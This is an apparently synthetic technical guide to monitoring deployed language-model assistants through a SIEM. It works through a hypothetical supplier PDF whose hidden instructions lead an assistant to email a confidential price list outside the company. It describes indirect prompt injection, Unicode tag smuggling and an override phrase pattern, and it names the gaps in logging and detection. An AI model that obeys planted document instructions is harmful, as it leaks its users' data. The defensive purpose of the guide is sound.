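# Security monitoring of deployed language models: input, model and output layers feeding a SIEM

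## What is monitored, and what a SIEM does with it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. A language-model application is the software around the model, which fetches documents for it, carries out the actions it requests and shows its answers to a user. Security monitoring means recording what goes into the model, how it behaves while it runs and what comes out, then searching those records for signs of an attack.

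Many organisations already have a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from laptops, servers, mail and other sources and raises an alert when something in them looks wrong. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) reviews the alerts. A language-model application gives the SIEM new sources of logs, which are hard to monitor because they contain mostly ordinary prose, and an attack may be ordinary prose too.

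### The supplier's PDF

At a hypothetical company, staff use an assistant built on a language model. The assistant works under the account of whoever is using it, so for a purchasing clerk it can open every shared file she can open and send mail from her address to anyone, without asking her to confirm. Her account gives access to the folder of supplier documents and to the confidential price list, which she needs for her job.

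The supplier has no account at the company and can only send in documents, which go into the supplier folder. One of these is a PDF that looks like an ordinary quotation but also contains instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI assistant to find the current price list and email it to an address outside the company. The supplier may have written the instructions, or someone who broke into the supplier's systems may have, but the monitoring problem is the same. The clerk asks the assistant to summarise the quotation.

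PDFs allow this by design. A PDF can hold both instructions for drawing a page and machine-readable text that software extracts separately. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) explains that nothing guarantees the two match.

The attack succeeds if the contents of the price list reach the outside address, as an attachment or pasted into the message. It fails if the assistant opens the price list and goes no further, or if the mail server refuses the message, though the SOC would still want to know. If the summary only mentions odd hidden text, the company has lost nothing. The attack involves no stolen password, malware or forbidden file. The clerk is allowed to read the price list and to email outsiders, so every action in the attack passes the company's access controls.

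### Eight stages, three layers

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the operation of such an application into eight stages. They assume the application uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for applications to find and call outside tools, though they say their position does not depend on it. They call the software that runs the exchange the "client". The model only requests actions, such as opening a file or sending mail, through tool calls, and the client carries them out.

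Monitoring covers these stages in three layers. The input layer covers all the text the model works from (its context), including user prompts, retrieved documents and tool results. The model layer covers signals produced while the model runs, such as token counts, timing and internal numerical activations. The output layer covers the answers, tool calls and data that leave the model.

| Stage | What happens | In the example | Layer |
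|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user submits a prompt | The clerk asks for a summary | Input |
| 2 | The client looks up the available tools | File reading and mail | Input (tool descriptions enter the context) |
| 3 | The client sends a combined prompt to the model | Her request, the company's standing instructions and the tool list | Input, then model |
| 3* | The application retrieves documents or stored memory | The PDF's text, hidden part included | Input |
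| 4 | The model produces an intermediate response and a plan of tool calls | A request to open the price list, later one to send mail | Model and output |
| 5 | The client executes the calls and gathers results | The file opens; the mail goes out | Output (the call), input (the result) |
| 6 | The client assembles the final prompt | The request plus all results | Input |
| 7 | The model produces the final response | The summary | Model and output |
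| 8 | The client delivers it | The clerk reads it | Output |

Zhang and colleagues note that stages 3, 3*, 4 and 5 can loop, and the attack happens in that loop. The PDF's text enters at stage 3*. The model requests the price list at stage 4, the client fetches it at stage 5, and its contents go back into the context. On the next pass, the model requests an email and the client sends it. Stages 6 to 8 run only after that, and they may deliver a good summary. A company that inspected only the clerk's question and the assistant's final answer would find nothing wrong.

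### Instructions and data in one context

A model can act on a sentence in a supplier's quotation because it receives the quotation and the prompt as one sequence of tokens, without the distinction that the application's designers make between them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the prompt as trusted, because the designers wrote it, and the data as untrusted, because it comes from documents, web pages or tool results.

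Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and their own test applications. They suggested that when an application passes retrieved text to a model, processing that text is a little like running untrusted code. They also described an attack in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, accesses private data and sends emails accordingly. The supplier's PDF is the same kind of attack in a different file format.

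Security engineers tend to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the developer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine can never read that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritise real instructions, marking which passages are data, or scanning for injection attempts, but these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology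 does not make.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Here the assistant is the deputy because it can open the price list, which the supplier cannot do. He forecasts, without claiming proof, that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, takes a similar view from the vendor's side, that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

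Howard's small test illustrates the confusion in recent assistants. He gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer also contained hidden material. Both assistants ignored the more suspicious hidden requests, such as one to identify their provider and version, but they solved a sixth problem that appeared nowhere on the page and said in their answers that it was not there. With one run per assistant and version, the test does not establish a failure rate. It does show that a model can notice hidden text and still do an extra task because of it. This is concerning because the attacker in the running example also needs only one extra task done.

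There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reports findings by the security vendor Barracuda, including an invoice email whose hidden text instructed a summarising assistant to add a false urgent task about changed payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analysed was. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's findings from a search of a large archive of public web pages. Google reported a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but described most of the injections it found as experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The technique is therefore in use and, at least on the open web, mostly crude. Little can be inferred from either finding about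 a targeted document sent to one company.

If injection cannot be ruled out, the damage it can do depends on what the model is able to do. David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the company's assistant would lose access to both the price list and the mail tool when it opened the supplier's PDF. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the clerk from asking how the quotation compares with the price list, which is the sort of task she wanted an assistant for. Monitoring is for companies that keep this convenience and therefore the risk that comes with it.

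### What else there is to catch

Injection is first on the 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a community project on web security. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) presents that list alongside older web vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues count fourteen categories of threat, a few of which come up repeatedly in monitoring.

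Data leakage can happen without an attacker. In one example, an HR assistant with access to the whole employee database answers a question about benefits and includes the chief executive's home address. Misuse comes from the application's own users, such as someone who asks for a phishing email, gets a refusal and keeps rewording the request. Runaway resource use covers loops that never finish and requests that trigger many expensive tool calls, resulting in a large bill or an outage. In model extraction, a customer sends tens of thousands of crafted questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers.

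Neither list gives stolen credentials their own heading, though Zhang and colleagues describe a thief using them to download model weights or replace a model with a poisoned copy. A thief who logs in as the clerk could also ask the assistant for the price list without any injection. The prompt would look normal, but a SIEM might still detect an unusual login, since SIEMs have always monitored logins.

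These threats leave traces on different scales. The supplier's PDF can do its harm within a single request, whereas an extractor's questions are unremarkable individually and become recognizable as an attack only when thousands are viewed together.

### How a SIEM works

*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) is a practitioners' guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, part of a set it produced with the US agency CISA and other partners. The work it describes is roughly as follows.

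The SIEM collects logs from many sources, which for the company would be the assistant, the file store, the mail server and the login system. Activity on a system that sends no logs goes unseen. In the guide's example, an organisation has connected only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts), so it sees nothing that happens on the other two. An unconnected assistant leaves the same kind of gap. But collecting more logs is not always better, because most vendors charge by the volume taken in, and useless logs make good detection rules harder to write. The directorate therefore recommends sending the original logs to a separate repository first and passing only the relevant ones to the SIEM, which also preserves an untouched copy for investigators.

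The SIEM then parses each raw record into fields such as time, user and action, and normalises the fields so that they agree across sources. One product may call a field "src_ip" while another calls it "sourceAddress", and clocks in different time zones need aligning. The clerk may be an email address in the mail log and a staff number in the file store, and until somebody reconciles the two, the SIEM cannot connect opening the price list and mailing it to the same person. The result is a set of events, each a structured record of something that happened.

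The SIEM then compares events with a baseline of normal activity and with rules. A baseline takes at least several weeks to build, and if an intruder is already inside during that time, their activity becomes part of what counts as normal. A correlation rule fires on a combination or sequence of events. For example, it might fire when three events that wouldn't individually justify an urgent alert happen in order: an outside document enters the assistant's context, a confidential file is opened, and an email is sent to an address the company has never written to.

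When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert and a person in the SOC decides what it means. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) sums up a SOC's duties as continuous monitoring, detection and response. An analyst with the price-list alert would open the PDF, read the assistant's records, probably ring the clerk, and then cut off the assistant's mail access. Some organisations automate part of the response with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), a companion system that runs prepared playbooks such as revoking a credential or blocking traffic. The Australian Signals Directorate advises setting up the SIEM properly before adding SOAR, because a badly configured SOAR can shut down legitimate work.

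According to the guide, a failed SIEM query often returns no report, which is easy to mistake for having nothing to report.

Last, the SIEM or its repository retains the logs. For organisations new to detection, the guide suggests starting with a minimum of one year for administrative and security events and 90 days for the informational logs that give them context. If the company learns of the leak in month five, when a competitor undercuts every price on the list, it may only be able to find out how the leak happened if the relevant logs were kept for a year rather than 90 days.

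### Guardrails, monitors and observability

Product pages use these words loosely, and one product may do all three jobs. The jobs are still distinct.

A guardrail can block or change a single input, output or tool call as it passes. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for an assistant used by SOC analysts. A proxy between the analyst's software and the model checks inputs for injection hidden in log entries, checks outputs for personal and infrastructure data, and keeps the conversation on topic. In the price-list case, a guardrail on the mail tool might hold any message to an outside address that contains a confidential document. It has to decide immediately, using only the information available at that moment, and if it blocks something wrongly, it stops someone's work.

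A monitor lets traffic through, records it and alerts a person when necessary. It can be slower than a guardrail and consider several events together, but the mail may already have been sent by the time the SOC reads the alert. The alert may still help the company stop a second theft, or sometimes catch an attacker who is still practising. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an injection, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. Each decision a guardrail makes is also an event worth sending to the SIEM.

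Observability tooling measures how well the application runs, through metrics such as response times, token counts, cost per request and answer quality. Its main users are engineers and whoever pays the bill. The same data can help with security. Token counts used to explain an invoice can also expose a runaway loop, and the supplier's PDF would probably show up as a summary that took more model calls than usual. But engineers aren't necessarily looking for an attacker, and a dashboard of averages will hide a single odd request.

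Observability systems can also leak data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging infrastructure stores the customer's full card number and security code in plain text. The company's assistant could likewise copy the price list into a log that far more people can open than the file itself.

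## Turning a conversation with a model into security events

A transcript of the clerk's exchange with the assistant would be of little use in a SIEM because it would not show whose permissions the assistant used, where the PDF came from or whether the mail server accepted the message. Correlation rules also compare fields, and a transcript has none. Software has to turn the exchange into events as it happens, and whatever it leaves out usually can't be recovered.

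### What a usable event contains

A usable event records who acted, on whose authority, and in which session and trace. A session is the whole conversation, while a trace is one request and everything it triggered, linked by a shared trace identifier. The event also records the model, the prompt version, what the application retrieved, which detectors ran and their scores, and the final outcome.

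Each event covers one step. The clerk's request sets off at least seven steps: the prompt arrives, the application retrieves the PDF, the model generates a tool call to open the price list, the client opens the list, the model generates a tool call to send mail, the client sends the mail, and the model writes the summary. Here is the event for the step where the client sends the mail, with invented values.

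| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-07 09:14:31 UTC | Orders the event against file and mail logs |
| Event type | Tool call executed | Separates acting from asking to act |
| User | Purchasing clerk, staff number 20417 | Links to her logins and other activity |
| Acting software | Company assistant, version 3.2 | Shows that she did not press "send" |
| Authority | Clerk's mail permission; no confirmation requested | Explains why access controls let it through |
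| Session | s-8821 | Finds the rest of the conversation |
| Trace | t-5f90 | Finds the other steps of this request |
| Model | Exact name and version that answered | Allows a rerun on the same model |
| Prompt version | Standing instructions, version 14 | Shows what the company had told the model |
| Retrieved | PDF q-311, external supplier, with hash; price list p-07, confidential | Shows outside text and secret data in one context |
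| Detectors | Injection classifier version 6: 0.31, threshold 0.80; attachment check: did not run | Shows what the defences missed |
| Action | `send_mail` to quotes@outside.example, attachment p-07 | Gives the destination and the contents |
| Policy decision | Allowed, mail policy version 9 | Identifies the rule to fix |
| Result | Mail server accepted, message m-6620 | Establishes whether data left |
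| Content reference | c-1190 in a restricted store | Leads to the full text |

The user and the acting software need separate fields. The mail server's log would show a message from the clerk's address, and an investigator with only that log might reasonably conclude that she had sent the price list to a supplier herself. A mail server doesn't normally record an assistant's trace identifier, so investigators need the message number to match the mail server's log to the assistant's.

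The entry for a check that did not run is easy to omit, but without it, an empty field could mean either that the attachment check found nothing or that it crashed. Scores also need the detector's version and threshold recorded with them, because a score of 0.31 may not mean the same thing in two versions of a classifier.

For retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues would log identifiers, search ranks, provenance and a hash of each snippet. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so a changed hash on a document nobody has knowingly edited suggests tampering. Provenance covers the source, the author or connector that brought the document in, and how recent it is. In the clerk's case, the SIEM can use provenance to identify q-311 as coming from outside.

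### Where to capture events

No single place has access to all of these fields.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | User, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results | Anything the developers did not instrument; other applications |
| Gateway | Prompts, answers, requested tool calls, guardrail decisions across many applications | Traffic that bypasses it; tools that run elsewhere |
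| Model provider's audit log | Use of the company's account and keys, administrative changes | Usually the individual user, if the application shares one key; what the client did with a tool call |
| Cloud control-plane log | Who created, changed or gave access to cloud resources | The meaning of the conversation |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections | The contents of encrypted traffic; why a file opened |

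Logging from application code comes closest to a full record, but every development team has to add it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for describing what running software does, notes that application code often executes tools directly. It encourages developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. If a developer adds a mail tool in a hurry and skips this step, the tool may log no events.

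A gateway spares each team that work. In *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, a post for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Soto calls it a chokepoint through which all model requests pass. He recommends that it log the user, application, model, provider and processing region, along with the policy version it applied, the decision, and any approval or exception. The post promotes Splunk's own product, and a gateway only covers applications that an organization has connected to it. A gateway also records a model's request to send an email, but the client sends the email elsewhere, so the gateway receives the result only if the client includes it in the context of the next model call.

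Small implementation choices can make these records incomplete or misleading. Ayenson's *Embedding Security in LLM Workflows* describes an experimental gateway at Elastic, another SIEM vendor, that forwards requests to a model, runs detectors on them and stores the results for searching. The published code keeps only the last message of each request, so a PDF that entered the context earlier would be missing from that record. It also records character counts as token counts. An English token averages roughly four characters, so a SIEM rule for high token use would fire far too early. The example queries group activity by connection, and Ayenson notes that adding a user identifier would let them count each person's attempts.

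The provider's log records calls that bypass the company's gateway and code, such as those a thief makes from another network with the application's stolen key. The control-plane log records preparation for an attack, such as someone widening the assistant's permissions or switching off its logging.

Official advice on what to collect mostly omits language models. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* (2025), a companion to the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, loosely ranks fourteen categories of log source by priority, from endpoint detection tools to Apple computers, but none covers AI or language-model applications. The list includes the sender, recipients, subject and attachment names from mail appliances, and all events from Google's Drive and Gmail. A company that followed it would therefore have a record of the price list leaving, but nothing linking it to a supplier's PDF.

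The list's advice on cloud services still helps. A company that rents bare infrastructure does much of its own logging, while one that buys finished software depends on the seller for it. A company buying an assistant as a finished product should therefore find out before signing which of the fields above the seller will provide.

The US standards institute NIST returned to monitoring in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers but offers no replacement list. The paper treats security as one of six categories of monitoring and includes logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties. It describes best practices and even common terminology as nascent, and reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

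### Common formats, and what they leave out

If each application uses its own field names, somebody has to write a separate parser for each application. Two open projects are trying to prevent this. OpenTelemetry comes from the engineers who run applications, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) comes from security teams.

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a model call or a tool execution. Spans that share a trace identifier make up a trace. Its conventions for generative AI sort fields by how strongly they expect software to supply them:

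| Requirement | Fields for model calls and tool executions |
|---|---|
| Required | Operation name; for model calls, provider name |
| Required in some cases | Conversation identifier and requested model, if available; error type, if the operation failed |
| Recommended | Model that answered, response identifier, token counts, reason for stopping, tool name |
| Opt-in | Messages in and out, standing instructions, tool definitions, tool arguments, tool results |

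Prompt text is in the opt-in row, so under the conventions software should not capture it by default. This is sensible for privacy but awkward for the SOC, because tool arguments are in the same row. With default settings, the clerk's trace would show that the assistant called `send_mail` and that the call succeeded, but it would omit the address and the attachment, which distinguish this email from every other one the assistant sent that morning.

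The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no dedicated fields for the human user or a guardrail's decision, both of which a security team needs, so the company must take those fields from elsewhere or add its own. For a retrieved document, the list requires only an identifier and a relevance score, and doesn't mention the document's source. The evaluation fields could hold an injection detector's score, although the examples given are measures such as relevance.

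The field names are also still changing. The general fields that OpenTelemetry uses for all kinds of software, such as error type, server address and server port, are stable, but those specific to generative AI have the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them in May 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

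A renamed field can disable a detection rule without causing an error. OpenTelemetry has replaced `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` with `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and removed `gen_ai.prompt` without a replacement. Software built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions is supposed to keep emitting the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones. Two applications at the same company can therefore log the same quantity under different names, and a rule that checks only one name will miss events that use the other. The SIEM's parser should accept both names, and each event should include the version of the conventions it follows.

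Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for measuring average response times. But if the company keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it discards the trace of the supplier's attack. Security events therefore need a route that bypasses sampling.

OCSF is more settled. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, and that the project keeps strict backward compatibility. AWS has a stake in this, since the post's author led the founding of OCSF. The profile attaches to existing event types, such as API activity. Tenzir, which documents the schema for its own security-data software, lists the model description as recommended and the message context as optional.

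In lmodel's *Class*, a third-party rendering of the schema, that context object has fields for the application, the service, the AI's role, token counts and an identifier for linking messages, but none for the prompt or the answer. OCSF's maintainers have begun working with OpenTelemetry's to bring the two domains together, but for now a company that uses both standards has to translate between them.

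Vendors' differing field names add to the translation work. Ayenson's prototype puts the prompt in `request.messages.content` and the answer in `response.choices`, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages`, so a rule written for one set of names won't match events that use the other. Splunk's add-on maps the fields for two gateway products, Bifrost and LiteLLM, but a company with a different gateway would have to map them itself.

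### How much of the text to keep

An analyst investigating the price-list alert will want to read the hidden instructions, but whether they can depends on a decision the company made before the attack.

| The log keeps | An investigator can still | An investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read the instructions; run a new detector over old traffic | Nothing, though the log now contains the price list |
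| Redacted text | Follow most of the exchange | Whatever the redactor masked |
| Hashes | Check whether the same document reached other users | The wording, and any match with a slightly altered copy |
| Scores alone | Count and rank suspicious requests | Any means of checking whether the detector was right |

Redaction software looks for patterns such as names, card numbers and email addresses, and replaces them. In this attack, a redactor that masks every email address would erase the destination of the stolen file, but it would probably leave the price list untouched because the list contains only product names and ordinary numbers. Replacing each address with a consistent label lets an analyst see that two messages went to the same place without knowing where. Outgoing mail should also have its recipient in a separate field that the redactor leaves alone.

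Hashes are useful as long as the original survives. A matching hash confirms that the PDF in the supplier folder is the file the assistant read. If the supplier has since replaced it with a clean version, the hash shows that the file changed but can't be used to recover the hidden instructions. Hashing also protects short values poorly. Unless the company mixed a secret key into the calculation, someone who obtains the log can hash every possible staff number until one matches.

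Logging only the scores gives analysts the least information. The classifier gave this request 0.31, well under its threshold. It may have received the hidden instructions and scored them as harmless, or the software that extracted the PDF's text may never have passed them on. The score doesn't show which fault occurred, and each needs a different fix.

For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. The text can then have stricter access controls than the operational data. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for a hook, which is the company's own code that receives messages before anything records them. The hook can redact or upload the messages, and it should run even for traces that sampling discards. The conventions do not yet define a common format for the reference, but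 list this as future work.

This arrangement suits the company better than the alternatives. The SIEM gets the fields, hashes and scores, and an analyst with an open case can fetch the text. The two stores need matching expiry dates, because an analyst can't use c-1190 to retrieve text that has expired.

### Access, retention and the law

A store of full conversations is an attractive target for attackers. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that tool arguments may be sensitive. Staff also paste in passwords and access keys when asking for help with an error message. Scanning conversations before storing them can remove many of these credentials, but the company should still replace any key it finds, because the model provider may also have received it.

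Few people need routine access to the conversation text. SOC analysts can do most of their work from the fields, and engineers can do theirs from timings and token counts. The company can require a case number before anyone opens a conversation, and log each access. This also protects the clerk, whose manager should not be browsing her questions to the assistant. Analysts should be careful about giving stored conversations to their own AI assistant, because the text still contains the supplier's instructions.

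The Australian Signals Directorate suggests keeping security events for at least a year, which favours keeping the conversation text, but the GDPR lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Setting separate retention periods for different kinds of record eases this conflict. The company could keep the event fields for a year and delete the text after 90 days, except where an investigation needs it. The drawback is that if a leak were discovered in the fifth month, the company would have a timeline of events but would no longer have the text.

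The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties begin once the high-risk rules apply to the system.

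An assistant that summarises quotations and sends mail would not normally be high-risk, but it might become so if the company let it rank job candidates. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the purposes logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, and does not require the full text of every prompt. A company should therefore be wary of treating the Act as a reason to keep everything.

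### Volume and cost

An application that handles one million exchanges a day, each producing 8 KB of logged text, generates 8 GB a day, 720 GB over 90 days and about 2.9 TB over a year. SIEM prices vary by vendor, region and contract, but at a hypothetical $5 per gigabyte ingested, the text would cost $40 a day, or $14,600 a year.

This is affordable for a business of that size, but the 8 KB figure applies to simple chat. An assistant that uses tools calls the model several times per request, and each call usually includes the whole history so far. If every call adds 8 KB and the application logs the full input each time, four calls log 8, 16, 24 and 32 KB, for a total of 80 KB, of which only 32 KB is new. *n* calls that each add *a* kilobytes produce *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes of logs, so a task with twenty calls would store more than ten times as much as it needs to.

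The comparison below uses the four-call case, with the same million exchanges a day and the same made-up price. It assumes eight 1 KB events for the version without text.

| Sent to the SIEM | Per exchange | Per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input of every model call | 80 KB | 80 GB | $146,000 |
| Each new piece of text once | 32 KB | 32 GB | $58,400 |
| Event fields, hashes and scores | 8 KB | 8 GB | $14,600 |

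Logging still costs money without the text, because a request with many steps produces many events. Greptime says an earlier OpenTelemetry design created a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced many small records that were painful to query. Even so, logging without the text costs a tenth as much in this example as logging every input in full. The 32 GB of text a day can stay in the separate repository that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, since ordinary storage generally costs far less per gigabyte than a SIEM.

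## The input layer: prompts, documents and tool results

The input layer covers everything that enters the model's context, so monitoring it means checking more than what the user types. Sobolik and George's *LLM guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Datadog, describes input guardrails as checks on the user prompt. But a clerk's request to summarise a quotation should not trigger a detector, even if the quotation contains injected instructions. The same guide recounts a flaw in Slack AI that the firm PromptArmor reported in August 2024, in which injected instructions made the assistant return access keys from private channels. Because Slack AI also read uploaded files, an attacker outside the organisation could plant the instructions in another user's file. A check on the victim's prompt would not have detected them.

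Checks therefore have to run on each piece of text as it enters the context, before the application joins the pieces and loses the record of which came from outside. The six kinds of check below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive.

| Check | What it adds to the event | Harmless text that can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation and hidden characters | Number of invisible characters; difference between raw and normalised text | Some flag emoji; Persian text; full-width letters in Japanese |
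| Phrase and delimiter patterns | Which rule matched, and where | Security training material; headings in technical documents |
| Schema check on tool results | Field name, expected and actual type and length | A software update that adds a field |
| Distance from ordinary inputs | Distance, nearest group of past inputs, version of the measuring model | A new project; another language |
| Trained classifier | Score, threshold, version | How-to text; short confirmations |
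| Second language model as judge | Verdict or probability, model and prompt version | An email in which one colleague asks another to do something |

### Characters, phrases and fields

The Unicode standard gives every character a number. Normalisation converts variants of a character, such as the wide letters in Japanese text, to one common form. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging how far the raw text differs from the normalised version, how many invisible characters it contains, and how many tokens it takes per character, since a disguised word tends to break into unusually many tokens. Invisible characters need their own count because standard normalisation leaves many of them in place.

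The tag characters, a block of 128 code points, mirror ordinary letters, but almost no font displays them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, a 2026 paper about hiding such characters in school assignments to catch pasted answers, several leading models read them as text and follow instructions written in them. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that they began as invisible language markers and now modify special character sequences, such as the Scottish flag emoji. A handful of tag characters after a flag is therefore normal, but several hundred in an invoice are not. A check for tag characters would also flag a teacher's watermark, which is an injection, though not a malicious one. It would miss the hidden instructions in the supplier's PDF if they are ordinary letters in white.

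Phrase patterns match wording such as "ignore previous rules" and text that imitates the markers an application uses to separate parts of its prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of three hash signs in a row, which also mark headings in many technical documents.

Pattern matching is fast but catches few attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used a set of keyword rules as a baseline for other detectors. The rules caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test and raised no false alarms on its ordinary prompts. But they flagged 23% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects (337 of 1,472), a higher rate than for the attacks.

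Looser matching catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. One detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) looks for partial alignments with known attacks instead of exact phrases. On one dataset, it raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, it raised the share flagged from 0.9% to 3.8%.

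A schema check compares a tool's result with the structure it should have. If a field should hold "true" or "false" and instead holds a sentence telling the assistant to delete a folder, the check catches it however the sentence is worded. Unexpected fields and very long strings are also suspicious. Schema checks work well for databases but badly for documents and email, where the expected content is free text of almost any length, so the supplier's PDF passes.

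The next check measures how unusual a text is for this particular application. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of a new input and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the centres of groups of past harmless inputs, the score is the distance to the nearest centre:

*d*(*x*) = min ‖*e*(*x*) − *c*ᵢ‖

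A high score can expose a strange request that contains no suspicious words. But a long price quotation with two hidden sentences will probably have an embedding similar to those of other quotations, because most of its text is ordinary. Splitting the document into passages makes the hidden sentences stand out more, but it does the same for unusual harmless passages, such as a clause about delivery to Norway. Zhang and colleagues propose this measure in a position paper, so it is unclear how well it would work at a real company.

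### Trained classifiers, and why their scores disagree

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It reads a passage and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags the passage if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, which is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items flagged.

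Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors without proposing a new one. Liu used two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office, banking, travel and chat tasks) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu first ran the tool calls that solve each task, without using a language model or planting any attacks, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and counted a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. A third test, BIPIA, puts instructions into emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

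| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless flagged | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: harmless flagged | τ-bench: attacks caught | BIPIA: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
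| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The "harmless flagged" columns use each detector's default threshold. The "attacks caught" columns use the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the same test. This makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because a company has to pick its threshold in advance.

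PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks that Liu used for scoring. It also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. This did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results carrying attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying new ones. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs in the same form as its training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since its training data included instructions planted in documents and tool results but none of the attack texts from these benchmarks.

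Detectors also raise false alarms on harmless tool results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool result containing only a notice that a password had been updated. Flagging 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless results would have stopped 59.8% of its tasks, because one task calls several tools. Sheltron, another detector in the comparison, accepts a label for the kind of text it is reading. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%, so the application should log the label with the score.

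The detectors ranked similarly by false alarms in the two simulated environments, but not by attacks caught. A company can easily measure false alarms by running candidate detectors over its own harmless tool results, but it should be much less confident about how many attacks its chosen detector will catch. None of these figures accounts for attackers who adapt to the detector. Liu notes that such adaptation would lower every detection rate in the comparison.

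In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated PDFs with hidden instructions and matching harmless PDFs, then ran Meta's PromptGuard on the extracted text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors on documents that an application retrieves to answer a question. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) ran its test on 524 held-out cases and also measured speed.

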